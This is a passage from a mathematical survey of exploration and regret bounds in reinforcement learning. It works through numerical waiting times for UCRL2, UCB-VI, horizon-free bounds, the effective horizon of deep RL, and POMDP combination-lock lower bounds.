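Jaksch and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) on some MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D. The bound holds when S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 log_A S, and T is at least DSA.

The hard MDP consists of S/2 copies of a two-state block. One state in each block gives reward 0 and the other gives reward 1, and an action moves the agent between them with probability 4/D. In only one copy, one action has a slightly higher probability of leaving the zero-reward state. The remaining actions connect the copies in a tree.

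The agent has to find the special action among roughly SA/4 candidates. Most attempts leave the agent in the same state, so it learns little from them, and the number of attempts needed to detect a given advantage in average reward is proportional to D. Finding an advantage of ε therefore takes on the order of DSA/ε² steps, compared with K/ε² for a bandit with K arms.

### Twenty states in numbers

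Take S = 20, A = 10, D = 40 and a tolerable average loss of ε = 0.01. These values meet the conditions of the lower bound, because 20 log₁₀ 20 is about 26. The bound keeps the average loss above 0.01 until step

0.015² · DSA/ε² = 18,000.

For UCRL2 with δ = 0.1, setting the guaranteed regret equal to εT gives

T = 34² · D²S²A · ln(T/δ)/ε² ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁵.

At one microsecond per step, the two times are 0.018 seconds and about 90 years. For the first 2 × 10¹¹ steps, the guarantee allows a loss of more than 1 per step, so it rules out nothing.

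Both times grow like 1/ε², apart from a logarithm, but they differ by a factor of about 1.6 × 10¹¹. The constants contribute the largest factor, (34/0.015)², which is about 5 million. The different dependence on D and S contributes a factor of DS = 800, and the logarithm contributes another factor of 38.

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the two constants are not strictly comparable, because 34 comes from a high-probability bound with a logarithmic factor and 0.015 comes from a bound on expected regret without one. They raise the lower constant to between 0.0152 and 0.0291, but only for MDPs with at least 24 states and larger diameters than in this example. Their construction cannot raise it above 1/32, and even that value would only increase the 18,000 steps to about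 78,000.

Some of UCRL2's long wait comes from the algorithm itself rather than from the proof. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 in total, so a confidence set wider than 2 excludes nothing. In the example, each pair needs about 1,240 visits before its transition set excludes anything. If the agent spreads its visits evenly over the 200 pairs, it plans for some 250,000 steps as if any action might take it straight to the best state. Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020), in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, report that UCRL2 and its variants have long burn-in phases even in simple simulated environments. Their variant, UCRL3, uses tighter confidence sets and ignores very unlikely transitions when it plans, and its burn-in was an order of magnitude shorter.

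The guarantee also assumes that the MDP never changes. Jaksch and colleagues allow for a known number of changes by restarting UCRL2 at growing intervals, but the regret then grows like T^(2/3). Allowing for one change raises the guaranteed waiting time in the example from 2.8 × 10¹⁵ to about 4 × 10²⁴ steps.

### Closing the gap

The extra factor of √S in UCRL2's regret comes from the confidence sets for transitions. As Bourel and colleagues explain, a bound on the total difference between two distributions over S states has to cover 2^S events at once. But the agent only has to predict the average value of the next state, a single number, to plan well. In *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020) use confidence sets that shrink when the observed variance is small, and obtain regret of order √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number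 of states that can follow any one action. If every action has only two outcomes, this matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms.

Other researchers replaced the diameter D with a smaller quantity. Two copies of an agent that play optimally from different starting states earn the same long-run average reward, but one may get ahead in total reward by a fixed amount. The largest such lead is the bias span, B. It never exceeds D and can be far smaller, because a state that is very hard to reach may offer little advantage. The lower bound on regret in terms of B is of order √(BSAT). Zhang and Ji matched it in 2019, up to logarithmic factors, but their algorithm needs an upper bound on B in advance and has to solve optimisation problems for which no efficient method is known.

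Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, removed both restrictions. Their algorithm, PMEVI-DT, estimates differences in value between states from the data and uses them to rule out implausibly favourable plans. Its regret is of order

√(BSAT) + B · S^(5/2) · A^(3/2) · T^(9/20),

up to logarithms. The leading term is optimal, but T^(9/20) grows almost as fast as T^(1/2) and has a much larger coefficient. The leading term dominates only after about B¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps, which is 10⁸⁸ in the example if B = 40.

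*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) cuts this burn-in to B²S³A, or about 130 million steps. Its algorithm, FOCUS, estimates the value of each action instead of searching through plausible MDPs, and adds a bonus that depends on how much the value of the next state varies. It also caps the difference between the values of any two states, and recomputes all values to convergence whenever a visit count has doubled. If the agent knows B, the burn-in falls to BS³A, or 3.2 million steps.

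Zamir and colleagues prove that an algorithm that does not know B must in general incur an additional regret of order B²SA, whereas one that knows B incurs only BS²A. Their proof uses two MDPs with very different spans and shows that no single algorithm can do better on both.

The table gives waiting times for the example with B = 40, the largest possible value. It leaves out constants and logarithms because the newer papers don't state them all.

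| Guarantee | Order of the waiting time | Steps for an average loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | D²S²A/ε² | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Fruit and colleagues, with Γ = S | DS²A/ε² | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Boone and Zhang | (BS^(5/2)A^(3/2)/ε)^(20/11) | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Zamir and colleagues, B unknown | BSA/ε², but at least B²S³A | 1 × 10⁸ |
| Lower bound | DSA/ε² | 8 × 10⁷ |

Boone and Zhang's guarantee has the best rate as T goes to infinity, but for this MDP it gives a longer waiting time than UCRL2's. The 2026 result comes within a factor of two of the lower bound on this rough scale. The problem is nearly solved in terms of rates, but not in terms of constants. For UCRL2, the constant and the logarithm together multiply the waiting time by about 44,000. If the same factor applied to FOCUS, its 10⁸ steps would become several trillion.

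FOCUS also has lower regret when the environment is less random. If every action has a single certain outcome, the regret with B known is of order BSA and grows only logarithmically with T. In the example, this gives a regret of about 8,000 and a waiting time of 800,000 steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Posterior sampling

An agent can also plan for a random MDP instead of the most favourable plausible one. In posterior sampling, the agent keeps a probability distribution over possible MDPs and updates it by Bayes' rule. At the start of each episode, it draws an MDP from this distribution and follows the optimal policy for it. The draws vary widely where the agent knows little, so some make a neglected action look attractive, and the agent then tries it.

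Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, adapt the method to communicating MDPs. The agent represents its beliefs about transitions with a Dirichlet distribution and updates it by adding 1 to the count of each next state it observes. For each well-explored state-action pair, the agent draws on the order of S samples, up to logarithmic factors, from a widened version of this distribution. The planner may use whichever sample is most favourable, which reintroduces optimism.

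The paper originally claimed a bound that grows more slowly with S than UCRL2's. Bourel and colleagues report that the corrected bound is of order DS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, and holds once T is at least S⁴A³, which is 160 million steps in the example. The proven rate is therefore no better than UCRL2's, although posterior sampling had performed much better than UCRL2 in simulations of episodic problems.

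### Logarithmic regret when one policy stands out

As with bandits, regret in a fixed MDP can grow logarithmically. Let g be the difference in average reward between the best policy and the best of those that fall short of it. Jaksch and colleagues prove that UCRL2's expected regret is at most

34² · D²S²A · ln T/g,

plus a constant that depends on how quickly each policy's average reward settles down. Leaving that constant aside, a gap of g = 0.1 in the twenty-state example gives a waiting time of about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ steps, a tenth of the earlier figure. With g = 0.01 the advantage has all but disappeared. The gap can be much smaller than that, since the example has 10²⁰ deterministic policies and their average rewards all lie between 0 and 1.

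*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes regret in a single MDP as typically growing linearly at first, then like √T, and logarithmically only at the end. A logarithmic bound describes this last phase, which may start very late.

The best possible constant for that phase is now known. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, gives an algorithm whose regret is K(M) ln T plus terms that grow more slowly, for every communicating MDP M. This matches a lower bound by Boone and Maillard. The constant K(M) extends the Lai–Robbins constant from bandits to MDPs:

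K(M) = the smallest possible Σ μ(s,a)Δ*(s,a), subject to Σ μ(s,a) · KL(s,a) ≥ 1 for every confusing MDP.

Here μ(s,a) ln T is the number of visits to the pair (s,a), and Δ*(s,a) is the loss from taking action a once in state s and playing optimally afterwards. A confusing MDP agrees with M at every state-action pair that optimal play keeps returning to, but has different optimal policies. KL(s,a) measures how well one visit to (s,a) distinguishes it from M. The agent therefore tries to rule out every confusing MDP with as little loss as possible. Unlike a bandit agent, it must also travel to the states where it wants to experiment, so μ must balance arrivals and departures at every state.

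This solves the problem only in the limit. The theorem gives no bound on when the slower-growing terms become negligible, so we can't derive a waiting time from it. Boone also shows that K(M) is discontinuous, so two almost identical MDPs can have very different constants. This makes it hard for an agent to estimate the constant of its own MDP from data.

### Where the exponential comes from

The bounds above are polynomial in the number of states S, although regret bounds for MDPs are often said to be exponential in it. UCRL2's regret is proportional to S and its waiting time to S², while the optimal rates are √S and S respectively. Jaksch and colleagues note that some older logarithmic bounds have a hidden additive term exponential in S, which their own analysis avoids.

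Learning time usually becomes exponential through the number of states S, because n yes-or-no variables give 2ⁿ possible states. A control panel with thirty switches has about 1.07 billion. With ten actions, a diameter of 200 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound rules out success before about 5 × 10¹² steps, or 56 days at one microsecond per step. UCRL2's guarantee takes effect after about 4 × 10³² steps. Each additional switch doubles the lower bound and roughly quadruples the steps needed for UCRL2's guarantee.

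These figures apply when experience in one state gives the agent no information about any other. In a factored MDP, the next value of each variable depends only on the action and a few of the variables. An unrestricted MDP with thirty binary variables and ten actions has about 10¹⁹ unknown transition probabilities. If each variable depends on only three variables, there are 30 × 2³ × 10 = 2,400. The agent can pool its experience from all states in which those three variables have the same values, so it doesn't need to visit every state. Ian Osband and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 2014 that regret can be polynomial in the number of these parameters instead of the number of states. The agent has to know which variables influence which, and the rewards need a similar structure. Planning may still be very hard, because factoring reduces the data required but not the number of states.

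The diameter can also be exponential in the number of states. One example is a ladder of thirty rungs on which each attempt to climb a rung succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends the agent back to the ground. This MDP has only 31 states, but reaching the top from the ground takes about 2.1 billion steps on average. If the only reward is at the top, where the agent can choose to stay, even an agent that knows the whole MDP takes that long on average to reach it.

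However, a large diameter is sometimes harmless. Suppose independent fair coin flips reset all thirty variables at every step, whatever the agent does. Any particular combination takes about a billion steps to appear, so D is about a billion. But the current combination has no effect on later ones, so starting in a good state instead of a bad one is worth at most one step's reward. The bias span is therefore at most 1, and a guarantee based on B is unaffected by the huge diameter, whereas UCRL2's waiting time grows with D².

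## Long horizons and the cost of exploration

In an episodic MDP the process restarts after every H steps, so a mistake can reduce reward only until the end of that episode. The agent doesn't have to return to good states on its own, so the bounds depend on the horizon H instead of the diameter. In a long episode, the agent may need to take many correct actions in a row before it sees any reward, and an early mistake can reduce reward over more steps.

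The agent plays K episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1. Its regret is the sum, over episodes, of the difference between the best expected total reward and the expected total reward of the policy it used. Dividing the regret by KH gives the average loss per step.

### A visible combination lock

Suppose an agent must open a lock with H positions and A buttons. At each position, one button advances the lock and every other button jams it until the episode ends. A display shows the current position, or that the lock has jammed. The agent gets a reward of 1 for opening the lock and nothing before that.

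An agent that presses buttons at random opens the lock with probability A⁻ᴴ in each episode, so it needs Aᴴ episodes on average. With 20 positions and ten buttons, this is 10²⁰ episodes, or about three million years at one microsecond per episode. Mixing random presses with the button that has produced the highest reward so far doesn't help, because no button produces any reward before the first success.

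An agent that plans its exploration uses the display to learn which button advances the lock at each position. It repeats those presses to return to the furthest position it has reached, then tries a new button there. Each failed episode rules out one wrong button at one position. There are H(A−1) wrong buttons in total, so the agent opens the lock after at most 180 failures, and after 90 on average if the code is random. These figures hold if the agent already knows that the lock is deterministic and that a jam lasts for the whole episode. An agent that has to learn these facts needs more episodes, but the number is still polynomial in H and A.

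When an episode earns nothing, the planner still adds an entry to its map, whereas the random agent learns nothing. Without the display, the planner could not build its map, and both agents would have to guess whole codes.

### How UCB-VI plans its exploration

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an algorithm that searches in this way without knowing that it faces a lock. It is called UCB-VI, for "upper confidence bound value iteration". Instead of UCRL2's set of plausible MDPs, it keeps one estimated MDP and adds a bonus like UCB1's to the value of each action. Chen and colleagues analyse a version for MDPs whose transition probabilities may change from step to step within an episode. The agent knows the rewards and repeats three operations:

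1. For each state s, action a and step h, it computes the share of its N past visits that led to each next state. These shares are its estimate P̂ of the transition probabilities.
2. It works backwards from the last step of the episode to the first and computes

   Q(h, s, a) = min{r(h, s, a) + Σ P̂(s′) V(h+1, s′) + bonus, H},

   where V(h, s) is the highest Q(h, s, a) over all actions, and V is zero after the last step.
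3. It plays one episode, always taking the action with the highest Q, and adds what it saw to its counts.

The bonus has the form

√(variance of V(h+1, s′) under P̂ / N) + H/N,

up to constants and logarithms. An action the agent has never tried gets the value H, the most that any episode could pay.

The backward computation lets the agent plan its exploration. Suppose the agent has found the first eleven buttons of the lock. An untried button at position 12 has a high optimistic value, and the computation carries this value back through the known transitions to position 1. The first correct button then also has a high value, because it leads to the untried button eleven presses later. An agent that gave bonuses only to the immediately available actions would have no reason to return to position 12.

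### Where the rate comes from

By the same optimism argument as for UCRL2, the regret is, apart from smaller terms, at most the sum of the bonuses along the agent's path. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the main part of that sum is at most

√(sum of 1/N) · √(sum of the variances).

Each of the SAH combinations of state, action and step contributes at most 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … to the first sum, which therefore grows like SAH ln K. For the second, it is tempting to allow a variance of H² at each of the H steps, or H³ per episode. But the variances along one path add up to at most the variance of the episode's total reward. That total lies between 0 and H, so H² is enough. Multiplying the two factors gives a regret of order

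√(SAH · H²K) = √(SAH³K).

The regret bound for UCB-VI has a second term of order S²AH³, which becomes negligible only after about S³AH³ episodes. Chen and colleagues describe a later algorithm, MVP ("monotonic value propagation"), that avoids this burn-in period. It uses the same kind of bonus but, like UCRL2, recomputes its plan only when a visit count doubles. UCB-VI estimates both the transitions and the values from the same data, so errors in one can depend on errors in the other, and there are too many possible dependencies for the proof to account for easily. The doubling rule limits the number of possible update histories enough that the proof can cover each one separately.

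The rate √(SAH³K) is the best possible for such MDPs, up to constants and logarithms. In the hard examples, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step until it falls into a state that gives no reward for the rest of the episode. Every action causes a fall with probability about 1/H, and at each step one unknown action lowers this probability by ε/H². Choosing the better action at every step raises the expected reward of the episode by about ε, since there are H chances to avoid a fall and each fall loses up to H in reward. Detecting such a small difference in probability takes about H³/ε² trials of each action.

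The table shows what these rates imply for S = 20, A = 10, H = 20 and a tolerable average loss of 0.01 per step. The figures leave out constants and logarithms. Optimistic Q-learning is "model-free", meaning that it updates its value estimates directly without estimating the transition probabilities, which saves memory.

| Guarantee | Order of the regret | Episodes until the average loss is at most 0.01 |
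|---|---|---|
| Optimistic Q-learning | √(SAH⁵K) | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| UCB-VI | √(SAH³K) + S²AH³ | 2.6 × 10⁸ |
| MVP | √(SAH³K) | 4 × 10⁷ |
| Lower bound | √(SAH³K) | 4 × 10⁷ |

The last two rows agree only because the table omits constants. With the constants in the monograph's proof, the lower bound on average loss never exceeds 0.0026 per step, so it cannot rule out a loss below 0.01 even in the first episode. No one knows whether UCB-VI needs its burn-in or whether a better proof would remove it.

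If the transition probabilities stay the same throughout the episode, the agent can pool its data from all H steps, and the leading term falls to H√(SAK). The waiting time is then about SA/ε², which is 2 million episodes or 40 million steps, compared with 800 million steps for MVP in the table. Chen and colleagues note that no one has yet achieved the optimal rate without a burn-in for this simpler kind of MDP.

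### Gaps and unlucky runs

As with bandits, regret can grow more slowly than these worst-case rates when a fixed gap separates the best action from the others. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, bound the expected regret of a UCB-VI variant by a quantity of order

H³SA(S + K^α)/gap,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the bonuses grow with the number of episodes. With α = 0 and bonuses that grow logarithmically, the regret is logarithmic too. For the example above with a gap of 0.1, however, the constants in the theorem put an average loss of 0.01 at about 4 × 10¹¹ episodes. The guarantee has a better rate than MVP's, but it doesn't give a shorter wait at this accuracy.

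Khodadadian and Moharrami mainly study the chance of an unusually bad run, a known danger for bandit agents whose exploration bonus is too small. They bound the probability that the regret exceeds x for every large enough x, whereas most analyses do so for only one threshold. A larger α raises the bound on expected regret but makes very large losses less likely. Tuning an agent to become nearly optimal as soon as possible on average may therefore not maximize its chance of being nearly optimal by a given time.

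### Discounted rewards and the factor 1/(1−γ)³

A discounted MDP has no restarts, but the discount factor γ gives it an effective horizon of about h = 1/(1−γ) steps. The cleanest results assume a simulator that lets the agent sample the outcome of any action in any state, so that it needn't travel there first. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, showed that finding an ε-optimal policy takes on the order of

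SA/((1−γ)³ε²)

samples, up to logarithms, for small enough ε. Later work extended the result to the whole range of ε.

The cube has the same origin as the H³ in the episodic rate. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, show that one round of planning brings any two value estimates closer together by a factor γ. If every round also introduces a new error e, the total error is at most

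e(1 + γ + γ² + …) = e/(1−γ) = he.

Values run up to h, so the next value can be estimated to within about h/√N from N samples per state and action. Adding this error over h steps gives a total of h²/√N, so h⁴/ε² samples are enough for a total error of ε. Fewer are needed in fact, because the errors cannot be this large at every step. As in the episodic case, the variances along a path add up to about h², the largest possible variance of the total discounted reward. The total error over h steps is therefore about √(h · h²/N), and h³/ε² samples are enough.

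The exponent depends on the scale used for value. The formula applies to values between 0 and h. For S = 20, A = 10 and γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 1% of the maximum value means ε = 1, and the formula gives 200 million samples. If values are divided by h so that they lie between 0 and 1, the rate becomes SA/((1−γ)ε²). At a fixed relative accuracy, the number of samples therefore grows only in proportion to the effective horizon.

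In *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012), Lattimore and Hutter prove a lower bound of the same order, SA/((1−γ)³ε²), on the sample complexity of an agent without a simulator. Their upper bound matches it up to logarithmic factors if each action has at most two possible next states. Whether an algorithm can achieve optimal regret without a burn-in remains an open problem for discounted MDPs, as it does for episodic MDPs with fixed transition probabilities.

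### Bounds that do not depend on the horizon

The episodic rates depend on H partly because a longer episode offers more reward to lose. To remove this effect, theorists assume that the total reward of an episode is at most 1, however long it lasts. The reward may come in small amounts or all at once, as in the combination lock. The transition probabilities must also be the same at every step, since otherwise a longer episode contains more to learn.

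The natural comparison is with a contextual bandit, where each episode is a single pull in one of S rooms, each with its own A slot machines. Regret over K episodes of this problem is at least of order √(SAK). If an MDP with episodes of a billion steps has the same regret, long-term planning makes learning no harder, at least in the leading term of the regret.

In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal posed as an open problem whether the number of episodes must grow polynomially with H. It need not, since the first version of MVP, from 2021, had a regret of order √(SAK log H) + S²A log H. In the same year, Yuanzhi Li, Ruosong Wang and Lin Yang removed the dependence on H, but their algorithm needed (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ episodes to find an ε-optimal policy, which is exponential in the number of states. A later polynomial-time algorithm achieved a regret of √(S⁹A³K).

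Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, reduce the leading term to that of the contextual bandit. Their regret is of order

√(SAK) + S⁸A³,

up to logarithms of S, A, K and 1/δ, and H appears nowhere.

H can enter the proof in two places. The first is the sum of 1/N, which can grow like log H because an agent may visit the same state H times in one episode. The earlier polynomial algorithm dealt with this by gathering enough samples at the start that later visits outnumber early ones by at most a factor polynomial in S, A and K.

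The second is harder to remove. The transition probabilities never change, but the value of a state depends on how many steps remain, so the agent must use one estimate of the transitions to predict the average next value for H different value functions. Guarding against an error in each of these predictions separately introduces a factor of log H inside the square root, or a factor of S instead if the guarantee must cover every possible value function.

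Zhou and colleagues avoid both problems by using the fact that the value functions are ordered. Rewards are never negative, so the optimal value of a state can't rise as the episode proceeds and fewer steps remain. If each value is rounded down to a multiple of a small number η, the rounded value of one state can fall at most 1/η times, since it starts no higher than 1. The rounded values of all S states together can therefore change at most S/η times, which leaves at most 1 + S/η different rounded value functions, however long the episode lasts. For 20 states and η = 1/400, the limit is 8,001.

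Rounding alone is too crude, because it can turn two nearly equal values into clearly different ones and so create variance that was not there. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat each state's value according to its distance from the average next value. They round only the values that are far from the average and handle the nearby ones in a separate error term. To bound that term, they show that the expected total of all the differences between predicted and actual next values in an episode is at most 2S, regardless of its length. The proof uses the quantity

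Φ(h, s) = 2 · Σ over states u of min{V⋆(h, s), V⋆(h, u)},

which is never more than 2S. On average, it falls at each step by at least the size of that step's difference, so the differences cannot add up to more than its starting value.

The algorithm also has to learn about states it has rarely visited. It plans for slightly less than the full episode and reserves the remaining steps. If it reaches an action it has not explored enough, it abandons its plan and explores until the restart. For 20 states, the reserve is less than one ninety-thousandth of the episode, and the loss from planning without it fits within the leading term.

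### What the burn-in does to the waiting time

For S = 20 and A = 10, the second term of the new bound is

S⁸A³ = 20⁸ · 10³ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹³.

An episode pays at most 1, so regret over K episodes cannot exceed K, and the bound is uninformative for the first 2.6 × 10¹³ episodes. At one microsecond per episode, that is about 300 days. The leading term √(SAK) exceeds the second term only after S¹⁵A⁵ episodes, or about 3 × 10²⁴, which would take 100 billion years at the same speed. These figures ignore the logarithms, but the theorem multiplies the second term by the square of log(SAK/δ). With δ = 0.1 and all constants equal to 1, this factor alone delays the first informative episode to about 5 × 10¹⁶.

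The next table compares the horizon-free results with the earlier bound, using episodes of 1,000 steps and again leaving out constants and other logarithms. The tolerable loss is now 0.01 per episode, or 1% of the largest possible reward. Two rows are sample-complexity bounds for finding one good policy and don't limit the losses during learning. One of them comes from a 2023 paper by Shengshi Li and Lin Yang.

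| Guarantee | Order of the waiting time | Episodes for a loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Wang and Yang, 2021 (one policy) | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ | 10⁵⁶, if the exponent is S |
| First polynomial regret bound | S⁹A³/ε² | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Li and Yang, 2023 (one policy) | S²A/ε² + S⁹A³/ε | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Zhou and colleagues | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| First version of MVP, with log H | SA log H/ε² + S²A log H/ε | 2 × 10⁷ |
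| Lower bound | SA/ε² | 2 × 10⁶ |

The older bound with log H is better by a factor of more than 100 million. Its second term is only about 28,000 for episodes of 1,000 steps, and a logarithm grows so slowly that much longer episodes hardly change the result. With a billion steps per episode, the wait is still under 60 million episodes. On this calculation, the horizon-free bound would give a shorter wait only if H had about 400 million digits.

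The new result matters more for theory. It shows that a long horizon doesn't increase the leading term of the regret, even by a logarithmic factor. Zhou and colleagues name the burn-in as the main open question. If it can be removed, learning in an MDP is no harder than in a contextual bandit in the worst case. If instead every algorithm must have a second term that grows faster than SA, the two problems differ at finite times even though their leading rates agree.

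Horizon-free bounds also don't help with the combination lock, because the lock needs a separate state for each position. Lengthening the lock increases S, and every bound in the table grows with S. Horizon-free bounds are useful when a modest number of states recur many times in a long episode.

### Comparing the bounds with deep reinforcement learning

Standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which represent policies or values with neural networks, mostly explore by adding randomness to their actions. They often learn to play video games well, even though this kind of exploration should fail badly by the combination lock argument. A worst-case bound in S, A and H cannot explain why they succeed in one game and fail in another of the same size.

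Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested whether more detailed bounds could predict how well algorithms perform in practice. They built a dataset called BRIDGE from 155 deterministic MDPs based on common benchmark games, including shortened versions of Atari games. They tabulated every state and transition of each MDP, which let them compute its optimal policy and the exact value of each bound. They then compared the bounds with the performance of two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, which received only the usual observations.

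For each action, Laidlaw and colleagues computed the expected reward if the agent takes that action once and then plays at random. Deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed when the actions that score best on this measure are also optimal, and tends to fail otherwise. The earlier bounds did not correlate well with success and failure.

They turned this property into a measure of difficulty that they call the effective horizon, which is unrelated to the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) of a discounted problem. Theirs depends on the game, not on the discount factor, and measures roughly how many steps ahead one must search to find the best next action when random play evaluates the positions at the end of the search. They analyse a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with several episodes of random play, and commits to the first action of the best sequence. It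 then repeats the search for the next action. In a game of T steps with effective horizon E, it needs about

T²Aᴱ

steps in total. The length of the game enters only as a square, and the exponential part contains E instead of T. For a game with 100 steps, four actions and E = 3, this is 640,000 steps, whereas there are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of actions.

For the combination lock, E is close to the full length H. Under random play, the right first button has a higher expected score than the others, since only it leaves any chance of a reward. But this chance is about A⁻ᴴ, so the agent needs a number of random episodes exponential in H to notice the difference. In a game that gives points along the way, the agent can identify the better action after a few episodes. Many benchmark games don't resemble the lock, which is why random exploration can succeed on them.

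Bounds based on this effective horizon tracked the results of PPO and DQN more closely than the earlier bounds on all four of Laidlaw and colleagues' measures. They also predicted the effect of adding intermediate rewards or starting from a pre-trained exploration policy. However, the games had to be deterministic and small enough to tabulate, and computing a game's effective horizon requires knowledge that a learning agent lacks.

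*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) removed the restriction to deterministic games. Its algorithm, SQIRL, plays at random to collect data and then improves its value estimates with a few rounds of regression. SQIRL's sample complexity is exponential only in the effective horizon, and its performance correlated strongly with that of PPO and DQN. Such a bound gives a waiting time for each game but not one that holds for all games, because the class still contains locks.

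Prior knowledge can shorten exploration much further. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark scores how efficiently AI systems act in unfamiliar games, all of which humans can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best score of a leading model at the release in March 2026 was 0.50%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, the foundation reports 62.7% for that model with its standard software, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. Neither result tests a regret bound, because the bounds concern an agent that starts without information about its MDP and must cope with the worst MDP in the class. A model trained on vast amounts of human text and code can guess what a key or a door is for before trying either, and people designed the games so that such guesses would often be right.

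## Hidden states and very large state spaces

The polynomial bounds for Markov decision processes assume that the agent sees the current state and has time to visit every state often. If the state is hidden, or if there are too many states to visit often, some environments take exponentially long to learn, no matter which algorithm the agent uses.

### A lock without a display

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a hidden state changes as in an ordinary MDP, but the agent sees only an observation whose probabilities depend on that state. Examples include a robot with a noisy sensor and a card player who can't see the other hands. The best action may depend on the whole history, because earlier observations help the agent infer the present state.

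Without its display, the combination lock from the previous section is still either on track or jammed, but the agent sees only how many buttons it has pressed. Every wrong sequence now produces the same H uninformative observations and no reward. Until its first success, the agent learns only which sequences don't work, so it might as well choose all its attempts in advance. An agent that acts at random can draw these attempts before it starts.

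If all Aᴴ codes are equally likely, the first n attempts include the right one with probability at most n/Aᴴ. The average number of episodes up to and including the first success is therefore at least

(Aᴴ + 1)/2.

For two buttons and fifty positions, this is about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ episodes, or 18 years at one microsecond per episode. With the display, the agent fails at most 50 times on the same lock. Without the display, each failure loses a reward of 1, so the average loss per episode falls to 0.01 only after about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ episodes, or 1,800 years.

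Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, prove a lower bound for a version of the lock with noisy rewards. The right sequence gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and every other sequence does so with probability 1/2. Finding the right sequence is the same problem as finding the best of Aᴴ bandit arms, which takes on the order of Aᴴ/ε² episodes. Their proof shows that no algorithm has more than a two-thirds chance of finding a policy less than ε from optimal within Aᴴ/(72ε²) episodes. For the fifty-position lock and ε = 0.1, this is 1.6 × 10¹⁵ episodes.

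The POMDP in this proof has only 2H states, or 100 in the example, and its transitions are deterministic. The optimal policy doesn't need a memory, since the current observation shows which position comes next. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that the bound still holds if the agent searches only among memoryless policies, or if it has a list of Aᴴ candidate value functions that includes the right one. In supervised learning, the number of examples needed typically grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and that logarithm is about 35 here.

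These bounds count episodes, so they apply even to an agent with unlimited computing power. Computation is a separate obstacle. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) points out that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete even for a fully known POMDP, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

### Learning without restarts

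The lock restarts after every attempt, but Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2005), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*, study an agent that has only one uninterrupted run. They assume only that the POMDP is connected, meaning that the agent can reach any state from any other, as in a communicating MDP.

Such an agent can't deliberately return to a starting state, because it can't observe which state it is in. It takes random actions until its starting state has little effect on where it ends up. If one random walk of k steps halves the difference between any two probability distributions over hidden states, ten walks in a row reduce it to about a thousandth. The length of each walk must also be random, because in a world that alternates between two states, the agent's final state after a walk of fixed length would always depend on where it began.

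The agent alternates between exploring and exploiting, with a planning length t that grows from one phase to the next:

1. It takes t random actions, then walks at random to reset itself approximately. It repeats this many times and estimates the probability of each observation after every possible history of up to t steps.
2. It computes the best t-step policy from these estimates.
3. It runs that policy for t steps, resets itself, and runs it again. This phase lasts much longer than everything before it, so the share of time the agent spends exploring shrinks.

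The agent never stops resetting itself, but the share of time this takes falls roughly like (log t)/t. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that a simpler version of the method, which tests every t-step policy, attains the optimal average reward in the limit with probability 1. For the version above, they also bound the number of steps needed to come within 2ε of the optimal average reward. The bound is polynomial in the number of actions, the number of observations and the time one reset takes, but exponential in the horizon time, which is how long the optimal strategy needs to get within ε of its long-run average.

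Because of the exponential term, the exploration phase for t = 10 needs about 4⁴⁰, or 10²⁴, trials with two actions and two observations, before multiplying by 1/ε². The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, but it can still affect the bound through the reset time. For example, if two halves of the world are separated by a door that opens only after twenty correct presses in a row, an agent pressing two buttons at random needs on the order of a million steps to get from one half to the other.

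Even-Dar and colleagues thought that no algorithm could do better in general, but did not prove it. The hidden lock shows that some exponential dependence is unavoidable even in connected POMDPs. A hidden lock that restarts automatically after every H presses is a connected POMDP, and an agent must still find the code to earn more than zero reward.

### When a short description is not enough

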